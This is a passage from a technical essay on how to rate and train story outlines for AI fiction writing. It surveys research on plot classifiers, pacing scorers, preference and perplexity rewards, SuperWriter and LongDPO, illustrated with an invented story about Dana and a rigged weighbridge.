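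The table lists the stages at which a rater could step in. The lengths for DOC come from Yang and colleagues, and the rest come from Wan and Chen. Some were calculated from their figures with simple arithmetic.

| Stage | Typical length | What a rater could check |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | 30–60 words for DOC, about 300 for a novel | Whether the situation is fresh and the conflict can carry a story of this length |
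| Synopsis | Longer than the premise; only for stories above 10,000 words | Whether the turning points follow from what the characters want |
| Acts | Three to six, with two to four sentences each | Proportions, and whether the ending answers the opening |
| Detailed outline (DOC) | 12–27 small events for 3,500 words of story | Order, repetition and missing causes |
| Chapter list | 10 entries for 10,000 words, 40 for 100,000 | Pace, gaps, and whether each chapter changes anything |
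| Notes kept during writing | 18,500 words by the end of one long novel | New facts, and promises that the story has yet to keep |
| Chapter | 1,000–2,500 words | Plan adherence, voice, dialogue and tension |
| Finished book | 10,000–100,000 words | Contradictions between distant chapters, repeated jokes and phrases, and the effect of the whole |

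## Rating a plan on its own merits

A dull outline would pass DOC's filters as long as its events were in order and did not repeat one another. Other researchers have built scorers that assess more than order and repetition, still without using any of the story's prose. Some learn to recognise one quality, such as even pacing. Others learn from people's opinions of whole plots, and others apply a definition exact enough for a program to check.

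### Real plots and damaged plots

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020), in *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring*, took their criteria from Aristotle's *Poetics*. Aristotle ranks the choice and order of events first among the elements of a story, followed by character, relevant content and diction. Their system writes short stories from Reddit prompts. One model turns the prompt into a plot, and another turns the prompt and the plot into a story. The plot is a string of verbs with labels for who does what to whom, and numbers in place of names.

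Instead of collecting ratings, the researchers made their own bad plots. They extracted plots from stories that people had written, damaged them in five ways, and trained one classifier for each kind of damage:

| Quality | Damage | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events across sentences | Shuffle the sentences | 96.6% |
| Order of events within a sentence | Shuffle the events, keeping each verb with its subject and object | 97.3% |
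| Choice of verbs | Shuffle only the verbs in a sentence | 95.8% |
| Character | Replace the next character to appear with a random one | 92.3% |
| Relevance | Pair the prompt with the plot of another story | 89.3% |

Each classifier estimates the probability that a plot is undamaged. While the plot model generates a plot, the system re-ranks the candidates by adding a weighted sum of these probabilities to the model's own score. The classifier for order across sentences helped most on its own, but all five together worked better.

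The classifier for order should give Dana's story a low score if the farmers read the calibration book before she has tested the scale. It should not penalize an orderly outline for being boring, because every undamaged plot, boring or not, counted as a good example in training.

Nobody rated the plots themselves, because people find the labelled verbs hard to read. Instead, the researchers had people judge stories for 110 prompts, with each story cut to 250 words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three best systems scored too close together to separate, and the one that used no plot scored slightly higher on overall quality. When judges compared two stories at a time, they preferred the ones with rescored plots for both relevance and quality, and the differences were statistically significant. The two results may differ partly because judges had to keep five stories in mind when they used the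 scale and only two when they compared pairs.

### A scorer for pacing

*Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents CONCOCT, a system meant to fix outlines that cover a long journey in one line and a single conversation in ten lines. It relies on a scorer that takes two short texts and gives the probability that the second is more concrete. The scorer compares pairs because concreteness is hard to define for a single text.

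To get training data, the researchers had ChatGPT summarise passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books. A chapter of about 5,400 tokens became a summary of 134 tokens, while a paragraph of about 70 became a summary of 59. The chapter summary has to leave out far more, so they labelled it as vaguer. They paired summaries on similar topics and cut them to similar lengths so that the scorer could not rely on topic or length.

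CONCOCT builds its outline as a tree, like DOC, but it always splits the vaguest event next instead of working level by level. Suppose that Dana's outline so far has these three events:

- Dana learns the truth.
- Dana tests the weighbridge with a load of known weight.
- Milan finds a pile of tickets in Dana's handwriting.

If the scorer gives "Dana learns the truth" a 10 per cent chance of being more concrete than the test and a 20 per cent chance of being more concrete than the tickets, its average is 15 per cent. The other two events will have higher averages, so CONCOCT splits "Dana learns the truth". It also rejects any new event that is not sufficiently more concrete than the one it came from.

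Annotators compared CONCOCT's outlines with others that ChatGPT had expanded level by level from the same 100 premises. They judged CONCOCT's pacing more consistent in 61.5 per cent of cases for outlines of about 27 events and 65.0 per cent for outlines of about 71.

The researchers then had ChatGPT write stories from the shorter outlines, and annotators compared excerpts of about 1,000 tokens. The annotators preferred the pacing of CONCOCT's stories in 57.2 per cent of cases, still a statistically significant lead. CONCOCT's margin over an even split was 7.2 points in the stories, down from 11.5 in the outlines.

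That fraction is only a rough guide, because annotators judged the outlines on whether their level of detail was consistent and the stories on whether it was natural and comfortable. When GPT-4 judged the stories on consistency, it preferred CONCOCT's in 59.2 per cent of cases. The writing method also helped the gain carry over from outlines to stories, because it turned every event into about 75 words. A system that could write 500 words about an important event might have evened out the level of detail in the other outlines as it wrote.

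Better pacing did not make the outlines or the stories significantly more interesting. Wang, Yang and colleagues doubt that uniform pacing is the right goal, because novelists often slow down for major events and hurry through minor ones.

The scorer is also less accurate than these results might suggest. It was right 90 per cent of the time on summaries like those in its training data, but barely above chance at picking out events that annotators had marked as too vague (55 per cent) or too detailed (54 per cent). The outlines may have improved anyway because CONCOCT averages each event's score over comparisons with all the others, which would cancel out some of the errors.

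### Training on opinions of plots

Steady pacing and a sensible order of events are only part of what people like in a plot. In *End-to-End Story Plot Generator*, Zhu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) asked people directly for their preferences and trained a model on the answers.

Each of their plots is about 1,000 tokens long and contains a premise, a setting, the characters and a two-level outline. The researchers first rebuilt DOC's planner with Llama 2, an open model, and used it to write about 13,000 plots. They then trained a smaller model, E2EPlot, on these plots to write a whole plot in one call. E2EPlot took 30 seconds per plot instead of 30 minutes, and GPT-4 judged its plots to be about as good.

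Annotators then compared 7,000 pairs of plots. The two plots in a pair always shared a premise, so a rater who dislikes androids, say, could not simply choose the plot without one. The annotators answered five questions about each pair and explained their first answer in at least 25 words. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the answers to each question and used each one to train its own copy of E2EPlot by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared plots from before and after the training, for 300 premises per question:

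| Question | Reward model's accuracy | Plot from before training wins | Plot from after training wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which plot is more interesting overall? | 60.5% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| Which would make a more interesting book or film? | 59.0% | 50.3% | 46.0% |
| Which creates more suspense and surprise? | 63.7% | 39.3% | 60.0% |
| Whose characters or events do you care about more? | 59.5% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
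| Which has the better ending? | 67.2% | 42.3% | 53.7% |

The reward models had learned something about people's preferences, but not much. On every question, the annotators chose the second plot more often than the first (42 to 32 per cent for overall interest), either because it was better or because they had just read it. Always guessing the second plot would therefore have been right about 57 per cent of the time for overall interest, compared with 60.5 per cent for the reward model.

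With 300 comparisons per question, only the improvement in suspense is clearly too large to be due to chance. The improvement in endings is borderline, and the one in overall interest is not significant at the usual threshold. Training was also brief, using at most 2,560 plots per question.

The question about the book or film matters most for anyone who wants to rate plans instead of books, because it asks raters to imagine the finished work from its plot. The reward model trained on it was the least accurate, and it was the only question on which training seemed to make the plots worse, though the difference could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some qualities are harder to learn.

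Zhu and colleagues did not generate full stories from any of these plots, though they point out that a system like DOC could. The 60 per cent for suspense comes from GPT-4's evaluation of the outlines, so the experiment gives no evidence that readers would find the full stories more suspenseful.

### Checking a plan with logic

Wang and Kreminski (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, use a scorer that needs no training. They describe a small story world to a program as a list of characters, facts that can change, and actions. Each action has conditions and effects. For example, Milan can sign a certificate only if he has the calibration book, and afterwards the certificate is signed. The program can then check a plan for three properties:

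- **Causal soundness:** every action is possible when it happens, and together the actions lead to the required ending.
- **Character intention:** every deliberate action helps the character towards a goal, and an earlier event gave the character that goal.
- **Dramatic conflict:** one character's plan depends on a fact that another character's action would undo, and at least one of them does not get to carry out the action.

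Dana cannot show the farmers the calibration book unless it still exists on the last day of the harvest. If Milan planned to burn it before then, the program would report a conflict. It would have trouble with the actual ending, in which Milan writes in the true figure, because the outline never gives him the goal of telling the truth. A reader can supply a motive, such as shame at seeing the farmers read his signatures, and may enjoy doing so. Wang and Kreminski note that many works of fiction deliberately leave intentions ambiguous.

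They used the program to test language models on three stories from earlier research. A secret agent has to kill a mastermind, King Jafar has to marry Jasmine in a version of *Aladdin*, and in a Western a parent tries to steal medicine for a child with a snakebite. The table gives the number of valid plans in 30 attempts, with the length of the shortest possible plan in brackets:

| Model | Causal soundness: secret agent (7 steps) | Intention: *Aladdin* (12 steps) | Conflict: Western (6 steps) |
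|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

So even the best of these models failed about half the time on a twelve-step story with five characters once every action needed a motive. Wang and Kreminski then tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on larger stories. It did best on causal soundness, with maps of up to 16 by 16 squares, although its plans for larger maps tended to skip steps. In *Aladdin*, adding one person to the chain of command between the king and Aladdin cut its success rate sharply. In a version of the Western where all the characters compete for too little medicine, the rate fell sharply when the number of characters rose from two to three, and again when it rose from ten to twelve. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones can probably handle larger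 stories.

The failures on intention would be easy to miss in an outline. In one, Aladdin kills the dragon because he feels threatened, then takes the lamp and casts a spell for no reason given in the plan. The model seems to have assumed a motive from outside the plan, despite an instruction in the prompt not to.

Some valid plans were no better as stories. In one, the parent takes the medicine from the child to heal the child, which meets the definition of a conflict even though the child wanted the medicine for the same purpose. In other plans, characters only thought about taking the medicine, because the program did not check whether an action was possible if nobody carried it out.

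A logical check may be more useful for repairing plans than for ranking them. When the program reported errors after every action, GPT-4o's score on the secret agent story rose from 13 to 29 out of 30. But someone has to define the story world by hand, and even *Aladdin*, with two places and one object, has 415 possible actions. Dana's story would need rules for back pay, redundancy money and marriage.

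A language model can look for inconsistencies without such definitions. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) compared how often plot holes were automatically detected in stories by people and by models. The detection rate was more than twice as high for model-written stories as for the human originals, and over 50 per cent higher for models' summaries of human stories. An outline is also a kind of summary, so a hole in it may be a missing step that the chapters would supply.

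### Twists that exist only in the plan

An outline can describe a story as having a quality that the prose has yet to achieve. One outline that Zhu and colleagues print ends with the heroine on her way to "a shocking revelation that threatens to undo all they have ever known", but it doesn't say what the revelation is. A rater comparing outlines for suspense may still give it credit.

LLM judges have the same difficulty. In a sample verdict on two plots about a haunted mansion, GPT-4 preferred the one with "several suspenseful and surprising twists". It marked the other down partly for revealing the murderer without enough build-up, although most of the build-up in a mystery happens in the chapters rather than in the plan.

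More specific questions help. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) instructs an LLM judge to rate film plots on four criteria: background, logic, development and originality. The judge must answer questions under each criterion, such as whether causes lead to effects and how predictable the plot is, and discuss strengths and weaknesses before giving a score. The scale describes in words what a score means. The judge must also keep the criteria separate, so that an unusual setting does not raise the score for originality of plot.

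A judge could answer yes to "Are the twists well-developed?" even if the outline only promises a twist. Such an outline would be harder to approve if the judge had to answer "What is the twist, and which earlier event prepares it?"

### Many outlines with the same plot

A rater who sees only one outline may find nothing wrong with it even if the model has written much the same plot forty times, and better questions about that outline won't reveal the repetition. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Kafka, in which a man who is late for his train asks a policeman the way, and had it write 100 continuations. In Kafka's story, the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and in 16 he mentions a bakery.

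Xu and colleagues turned this observation into a score for how unusual an event is. They cut the story off at several points before the event and have a model write 20 continuations from each point. GPT-4 then checks how many of the continuations contain a similar event. If 12 out of 20 do, the event scores −ln(12/20), or 0.5, at that point. If only one does, the event scores 3.0. The final score is a weighted average over all the points, with more weight on earlier ones, because an event that the model generates from the opening alone is more predictable than one it generates only when the story is cut off a page before the event.

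The researchers scored stories based on Reddit prompts and on Wikipedia summaries of television episodes, which resemble outlines. Human plots scored well above those of GPT-4 and Llama 3 on both. Llama 3's events appeared in GPT-4's continuations almost as often as in Llama 3's own, so mixing the two models would add little variety. The score correlated moderately (0.55) with people's ratings of how surprising an event was.

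An unusual event, such as a meteorite striking Dana in line 4, is not necessarily a good one. Scoring is also expensive, since a 500-word story in ten segments takes 910 model calls and costs about $7. A ten-line outline would take the same number of calls if each line counted as a segment.

Newer models still have the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) compared stories of 200 to 300 words by people and by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Given three stories from the same prompt, human annotators and an automatic method judged which of two was closer in narrative to the third. The annotators agreed with each other 86 per cent of the time, and the automatic method, which was used for the main results, agreed with them 82 per cent of the time.

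When a model wrote the third story, and the other two were by a human and a model, the human story was closer to it in only 9 to 17 per cent of cases. Most of the larger models' stories were also very close to each other. A second story by the same model was closer to the first in 80 to 90 per cent of its comparisons, while a second human story was closest to the first in only 31 per cent. Telling the models what to avoid made little difference, and neither did sampling with more randomness.

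Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found a more obvious kind of repetition. They asked four smaller models for 20,000 stories, with only "Write a story" or a similar phrase as the prompt. Just over half of the stories contain the word "lighthouse", and 26.5 per cent have a character called Elias. Plotter's example about the failed counter-attack also has a character called Elias. A developer can change a name with search and replace, and can avoid most lighthouses by supplying a premise about something else, such as a weighbridge, but neither fix changes the plot.

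Sameness also makes best-of-n selection less useful, because a rater choosing among eight outlines with the same plot is mostly comparing their wording. Some premises make this more likely than others. Xu and colleagues found that prompts that led to predictable stories from GPT-4 tended to do so for human writers as well (a correlation of 0.48), so it may help to compare several premises before writing any outlines.

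### Two outlines of Dana's story

Suppose that a developer has to choose between the ten-line outline of Dana's story, which will be outline A here, and this outline B:

1. Dana discovers that the weighbridge reads light, and her world falls apart.
2. She has to choose between her marriage and the truth.
3. Pinter, a farmer, joins her search for answers.
4. Together they uncover the full extent of the conspiracy.
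5. The manager will stop at nothing to silence them.
6. In a devastating twist, Milan reveals a secret that changes everything.
7. Dana confronts her deepest fears and makes an impossible decision.
8. The truth comes out, and the town begins to heal.

A rater scores both outlines from 1 to 5 on the four criteria from *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*. The rater starts with a quick impression, then answers specific questions, and finally reads eight more outlines that the same model wrote from the same premise. All the scores are invented:

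| Criterion | A, quick | B, quick | A, specific questions | B, specific questions | A, after the batch | B, after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Logic | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Development | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Originality | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** | **15** | **16** | **9** | **14** | **9** |

The quick scores for A and B are equal because B seems so eventful. B has a conspiracy, a threat and a devastating twist, while A follows a woman filling in tickets.

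The specific questions distinguish the two outlines. For logic, the rater asks what causes each event, and B does not explain how Dana and Pinter uncover anything. For development, the rater asks what the twist is and what prepares the reader for it. In A, the twist is Milan's statement that honest weights would have closed the factory ten years ago, and the manager's earlier worry about paying for too much beet prepares the reader for it. B has only "a secret that changes everything", which a model writing the chapters would have to invent. The background score does not distinguish the outlines because both have the same premise.

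A direct comparison might have broken the tie sooner, because B's lack of detail is easy to see beside A. But a comparison shows only which outline is better, and both may be poor. Zhu and colleagues allowed for this by letting their annotators answer "neither", and the annotators did so for 24 per cent of the pairs when asked about the ending. Comparing every pair also becomes slow as the batch grows, because ten outlines make 45 pairs.

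In six of the eight new outlines, Dana also leaves the evidence where the farmers will find it. The ending that looked original in A is the model's usual one, so A's originality score drops from 4 to 2. Seven of the ten outlines share an ending, so the developer has four endings to choose from instead of ten.

In one of the two remaining new outlines, Dana signs the last certificate herself and leaves the false figure in. If this outline matches A on the other three criteria and gets a 5 for originality, it scores 17 to A's 14. A rater who had seen only A and B would have chosen A.

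## Scoring a plan by the text that follows from it

A rater who gives 17 points to the outline in which Dana signs the false certificate is predicting that it will lead to a good story. A developer can also wait for the text and score the plan by it, which is what Uesato and colleagues mean by judging a step by its results. The text can be the next chapter of an existing novel, which a plan can help a model predict. Or the model can write several drafts from the plan, and a judge can score them.

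### Planning the next chapter of a real novel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, use existing novels. Their model reads a bundle of notes about a novel, reasons about them and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. The notes, which they call story information, contain:

- a sketch of the whole book
- a summary of the chapters so far
- descriptions of the three main characters
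- the full text of the previous chapter
- a short synopsis of the next chapter, on average 7.4 per cent of its length

The synopsis for chapter 15 of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods* includes the sentence "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing." In the novel, Carl expects one of Peter's staff on the phone but hears Peter himself, whom he has spoken to perhaps twice. The plan should supply some of the chapter's detail that the synopsis leaves out.

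A frozen copy of the model, called the generator, scores the plan by estimating how likely the real chapter is, once with the plan and once without it. It assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that the novelist wrote, and doesn't write any text itself at this stage.

### Perplexity and the reward

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

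PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Suppose each word in "The soup was beetroot" is one token, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.004. Their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 10. A plan that mentions beetroot soup might raise the last probability to 0.064, which would lower the perplexity to 5.

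Gurung and Lapata define a plan's improvement as the percentage by which it lowers the perplexity of the real chapter:

I = [1 − PPL(y|x,a) / PPL(y|x)] × 100

Here y is the chapter, x is the story information and a is the plan. If the perplexity is 20.0 without the plan and 19.7 with it, the improvement is 1.5 per cent. The reward rises in steps:

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
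| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

So this plan earns 0.9.

A 1.5 per cent improvement in perplexity compounds across tokens, making a chapter of 2,500 tokens about 26 quadrillion times as likely. The lowest step, a reward of 0.5, is much easier to reach. Raising the probability of the single word "beetroot" from 0.004 to 0.064 in a chapter of that length is enough, because it improves the perplexity by 0.11 per cent.

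Gurung and Lapata set the first step low because the untrained model had almost nothing to learn from. Its plans made the real chapters 0.06 per cent harder to predict on average. They trained the model with GRPO, using groups of sixteen plans for the same chapter. If all sixteen plans earn the same reward, such as zero, the model learns nothing from the group.

### What readers thought of the chapters

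The data came from 30 novels, nearly all published in 2024, probably after the main models' training data was collected. Gurung and Lapata used 22 of them (1,004 chapters) for training, four for choosing the best version of the model, and four for testing. The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to plan and to write.

For the test, people who work in creative writing read the story information and two versions of the next chapter, and chose the one they preferred. Each comparison of two methods used twenty pairs of chapters, with one judgement per pair. The counts below, which follow from the percentages in the paper, give wins, ties and losses for the chapters written from trained plans:

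| Quality | Against no plan | Against an untrained plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9–3–8 | 10–4–6 |
| Characters | 7–5–8 | 8–7–5 |
| Creativity | 13–4–3 | 12–3–5 |
| Development | 9–3–8 | 10–5–5 |
| Language | 12–5–3 | 10–3–7 |
| Overall preference | 13–3–4 | 11–3–6 |

Chapters written from trained plans did clearly better on creativity and language than chapters written without a plan. Their lead in overall preference was only just larger than chance would explain. The two were about even on plot, where a plan might be expected to help most.

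Only the comparison with untrained plans isolates the effect of the reward, because both methods plan first. The trained plans led on every quality, but if the two kinds of plan were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would still occur about one time in three. Results were weaker for the smaller 3B model, whose trained plans beat writing without a plan by only 9 to 8, with three ties, and lost to its untrained plans on creativity by 8 to 5.

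Gurung and Lapata also trained the generator directly on the real chapters, without any planning. Its output was very repetitive, probably because a thousand chapters are too few for this kind of training, and it lost to chapters written from the trained plans 18 times out of 20. Training the model to plan therefore made better use of the same data.

The results by genre rest on even fewer judgements. Some of the four test books count towards two genres:

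| Genre | Improvement, untrained plans | Improvement, trained plans | Trained plan against no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% | 5–0–0 |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% | 4–2–4 |
| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% | 2–1–2 |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% | 6–2–2 |

All five science fiction chapters come from one novel, *The Mercy of Gods*, so the method's win on all five may reflect that book more than the genre. The paper's abstract also lists fantasy as a genre where the method works especially well, but readers of the fantasy chapters were evenly split.

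### Does a likelier chapter mean a better plan?

The reward rests on the assumption that a plan which makes the real chapter more likely will also help the model write a better one. Gurung and Lapata tested this on 60 comparisons and found a statistically significant but weak correlation of 0.33 between a plan's improvement and the readers' preference. The true correlation may be stronger, because the readers' judgements were noisy. When three people judged the same pairs, their agreement was only 0.21 on overall preference and 0.06 on language, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

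There is a good reason to treat the novelist's chapter as a target, which is that readers always preferred it to the models' versions. But it is only one of the good chapters that could follow. Suppose that Dana's story were a published novel, that "Tickets" were the real chapter 4, and that its perplexity were 20.0 without a plan. Two plans might score as follows:

- **Plan 1:** Milan brings Dana soup, watches her write down the true weight and says nothing. The perplexity falls to 19.7, and the plan earns 0.9.
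- **Plan 2:** Dana makes Milan read the display aloud, and writes down the true weight while he is still saying the false one. The perplexity rises to 20.3, and the plan earns 0.

Plan 2 gets a reward of zero because it leads the model to predict a conversation that the novelist did not write, even though an editor might well prefer its scene.

The synopsis limits this problem, since it would state under either plan that Dana writes the true weight in front of Milan. But the synopsis is a summary of the real chapter, so the novelist has already chosen what happens. The sketch of the whole book likewise comes from summaries of all its chapters, including the last. The reward can therefore measure how well a plan fills in events the novelist chose, but not whether Dana should have gone to the police instead, which is the kind of question a rater of outlines has to answer.

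A poor plan can also earn a high reward. Gurung and Lapata print two plans for chapter 10 of *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, in which girls at a home for unwed mothers cast a spell on their doctor. The untrained model's plan begins with garbled filler but then describes the chapter scene by scene. It improves the perplexity by 1.50 per cent, for a reward of 0.9. The trained model's plan retells earlier events, describes the spell, and then lists about ten endings for the chapter, one of which is that the readers have enjoyed the story. It improves the perplexity by 2.58 per cent and earns the full reward.

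Few human raters would rank these two plans in that order. One likely explanation is that the trained model's plans copy more of the story information. In the untrained model's plans, 60.7 per cent of three-word sequences did not occur in the story information, compared with 29.8 per cent after training. The generator had the story information in both cases, but repeating the relevant names and events next to the chapter may help a small model use them. Gurung and Lapata suggest that more training data, or a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, might reduce the repetition in the plans.

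*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) later used next-chapter prediction as one of its test tasks. Neither study can use the reward on a new story, because there is no real chapter to compare with.

### SuperWriter: a tree of plans, drafts and revisions

When no next chapter exists, the model has to write one. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SuperWriter*, train a 7B model to write in three stages: plan, draft and revision. It first imitates 4,000 examples of each stage, which a group of GPT-4o agents wrote in response to requests from real users. The requests cover many kinds of long text, including fiction. The model then trains on its own work, in five steps:

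1. For one request, it writes five plans, four drafts from each plan and three revisions of each draft, which makes 60 finished texts.
2. An LLM judge scores each finished text three times, on six qualities chosen to suit the request, and the scores are averaged.
3. A program ranks the texts. The top sixth get a reward of +2, the next sixth +1, the middle third 0, the next sixth −1 and the bottom sixth −2.
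4. Each draft gets the average reward of its revisions, and each plan gets the average of its drafts.
5. The program picks pairs for DPO. It prefers the best plan to each of the two worst. For the two best plans, it prefers the best draft to the worst, and for each of those best drafts, the best revision to the worst.

The paper calls this Monte Carlo tree search. That method usually explores promising branches further than others, but here every plan gets the same number of drafts.

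A smaller tree shows the calculation. Plan A is the outline in which Dana leaves the calibration book on the counter, plan B is the vague one about a conspiracy, and plan C is the one in which she signs the false certificate. Each has two drafts, and each draft has two revisions. The scores are invented:

| Draft | Scores of its revisions | Rewards | Draft's average | Plan's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
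| A1 | 8.2, 7.9 | +2, +1 | 1.5 | A: 1.0 |
| A2 | 7.8, 7.1 | +1, 0 | 0.5 | |
| B1 | 7.3, 6.4 | 0, −1 | −0.5 | B: −1.0 |
| B2 | 6.2, 5.9 | −1, −2 | −1.5 | |
| C1 | 8.7, 7.0 | +2, 0 | 1.0 | C: 0.0 |
| C2 | 6.8, 5.5 | 0, −2 | −1.0 | |

Plan A scores highest, so training makes the model more likely to write plans like A and less likely to write plans like B or C. Training also favors draft A1 over A2, draft C1 over C2, and, for both A1 and C1, the higher-scoring revision over the lower-scoring one. The twelve finished stories produce six pairs, two of which compare plans.

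The highest-scoring story, at 8.7, came from plan C, which training now discourages. This is partly because the example is small; with five plans, the runner-up would not be among the two worst. But a plan that leads to one excellent draft and three poor ones can still rank that low. Whether this is a mistake depends on the use, since a developer who can write twenty drafts and keep the best might prefer plan C.

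The tree helps with credit assignment because several drafts share each plan. The plan can't explain a difference in score between drafts A1 and A2, but it may well explain a difference between the average scores of plans A and B. The averages are still noisy. If luck in drafting and luck in revising each add a variance of 1 to a text's score, an estimate of a plan's quality from one finished text has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4. With four drafts and three revisions of each, the standard error falls to √(1/4 + 1/12), or about 0.6. More revisions would reduce it only slightly, because most of the remaining error comes from having only four drafts.

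The score also depends on the writer. If a 7B model can't handle Milan's silence, it will turn plan A into a dull story, and the plan will score badly even though a better writer could have used it. This is useful for training that same model, since it learns to make plans it can carry out, but the score is a less reliable judgement of the plan for other writers.

Ranking adds another risk because the top ten of the 60 texts always get +2 and the bottom ten always get −2, however close their scores are. If the scores are bunched as tightly as those of Wan and Chen's judge, much of the ranking could be noise, and the model would be trained as if the differences were large.

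### How much the tree contributes

On WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing tasks, the finished SuperWriter model scored 8.51 out of 10, compared with 7.43 for the Qwen model it started from. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 8.55. In literature and art, one of its two weakest fields, SuperWriter scored 8.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.6. A trained critic model gave all these scores.

The gain of about one point combines the effects of imitating GPT-4o's work and of DPO on pairs from the tree. According to the abstract of the version published in 2026, ablation studies, which remove one part of a system at a time, confirm that the DPO step is effective. The most useful ablation for judging the supervision of plans would keep the 60 finished texts and the judge, but train only on pairs of finished texts. Any advantage the full method had over that version would come from passing the scores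 back to the plans and drafts. SuperWriter ranks first on one of two quality scales in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026), but that study compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate this effect either.

### LongDPO: scoring each passage as it appears

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test, comparing training on whole texts with training on parts of them. Its method doesn't use a plan. The model writes a long text in up to four passages of at most 2,048 tokens each, and generates four versions of each passage. An LLM judge sees the preceding passages and scores each version from 1 to 5 on seven principles.

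The search decides where to continue by adding a bonus to a passage's average score v. The bonus is larger for passages that it has visited less often. In the published version of the paper, Ping and colleagues use

v + α × √(2 ln(N / (1 + n)))

where n counts visits to the passage, N counts visits to the one before it, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α at 0.5 and N at 8, a passage that scores 3.5 after one visit gets 4.33, while one that scores 3.7 after three visits gets 4.29. The search would try the first, in case its lower score was bad luck. It also keeps a list of facts from the passages so far and skips any passage that contradicts them.

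At each of the four levels, the method pairs the best consistent passage with a random alternative. If the best passage's average score is 2.5 or less, the judge writes suggestions and the model rewrites the passage. DPO then compares two continuations of the same opening instead of two complete texts.

In LongDPO, the preferred passage is the one that scores highest on its own, whereas SuperWriter scores a plan only by the finished texts written from it. If Milan confesses in the first passage of Dana's story, the scene may be moving and score 4.5, but it hurts the story two passages later, when Dana has nothing left to discover. LongDPO would probably still train the model to prefer the confession.

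Ping and colleagues tested two models that earlier researchers had already trained for long texts. GPT-4o scored the quality of the results out of 100:

| Training | Llama, all lengths | Llama, over 4,000 words | Qwen, all lengths | Qwen, over 4,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.1 | 79.2 | 85.1 | 78.1 |
| DPO on whole texts | 85.7 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 |
| DPO on passages, without rewriting | 86.3 | 79.5 | 85.1 | 80.2 |
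| Full LongDPO | 88.3 | 85.1 | 88.5 | 85.4 |

The full method beats ordinary DPO by about three points, and by more on the longest texts. Most of this advantage disappears without the rewriting. Scoring passages instead of whole texts adds 0.6 points for Llama and nothing for Qwen, and on texts over 4,000 words it helps one model and hurts the other. The judge's suggestions seem to matter more than scoring by passage, because they give the model better examples to learn from.

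The size of the gain on long texts also depends on the method's threshold for rewriting. Averaged over three thresholds, the full method's scores on texts longer than 4,000 words drop to 81.9 and 83.2. Human judges preferred its texts to those of the original models in 62 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the quality being judged, but they did not compare them with texts from ordinary DPO.

### What it costs to wait for the text

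Gurung and Lapata's reward takes little compute once the novels are collected, because the generator processes the real chapter instead of writing a new one. One pass through their training set involves about 16,000 plans, sixteen per chapter. A person reading a chapter of average length for each plan, at 240 words a minute, would need about 2,000 hours. The method avoids this reading but requires novels and good summaries of their chapters, and Gurung and Lapata took the summaries from a study-guide website.

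Researchers still use human readers to check whether the training worked. Each comparison of two chapters took a reader half an hour on average, even with summaries in place of the rest of the novel. At that rate, the 240 comparisons for the two model sizes would have taken about 120 hours.

SuperWriter needs no existing book, but to produce two pairs of plans for each request, the model has to write 20 drafts and 60 revisions, and the judge has to score texts 180 times. Wu, Bai and colleagues kept each training example within 32,000 tokens, far short of a novel. For a 100,000-word book, the 60 revisions would total six million words. If each draft took 154 model calls, as a novel did in Wan and Chen's system, the 20 drafts alone would take about 3,000 calls.

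Nobody will read six million words to choose between five outlines, so at this length the method depends on a model judge. If the judge gives high scores to descriptions of pounding hearts, the plans that lead to them will be chosen. A developer can check the judge's scores by asking people to read one text from the best plan and one from the worst. This takes a reader 25 minutes for two 3,000-word stories and about 14 hours for two 100,000-word novels.

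## Whether a better plan gives a better book

A developer who has people rate only the outlines assumes that better outlines lead to better books. If that is wrong, the raters are just picking outlines that read well as outlines. To test the assumption, someone has to rate the outlines and the prose separately and compare the ratings.

### Seven systems ranked twice

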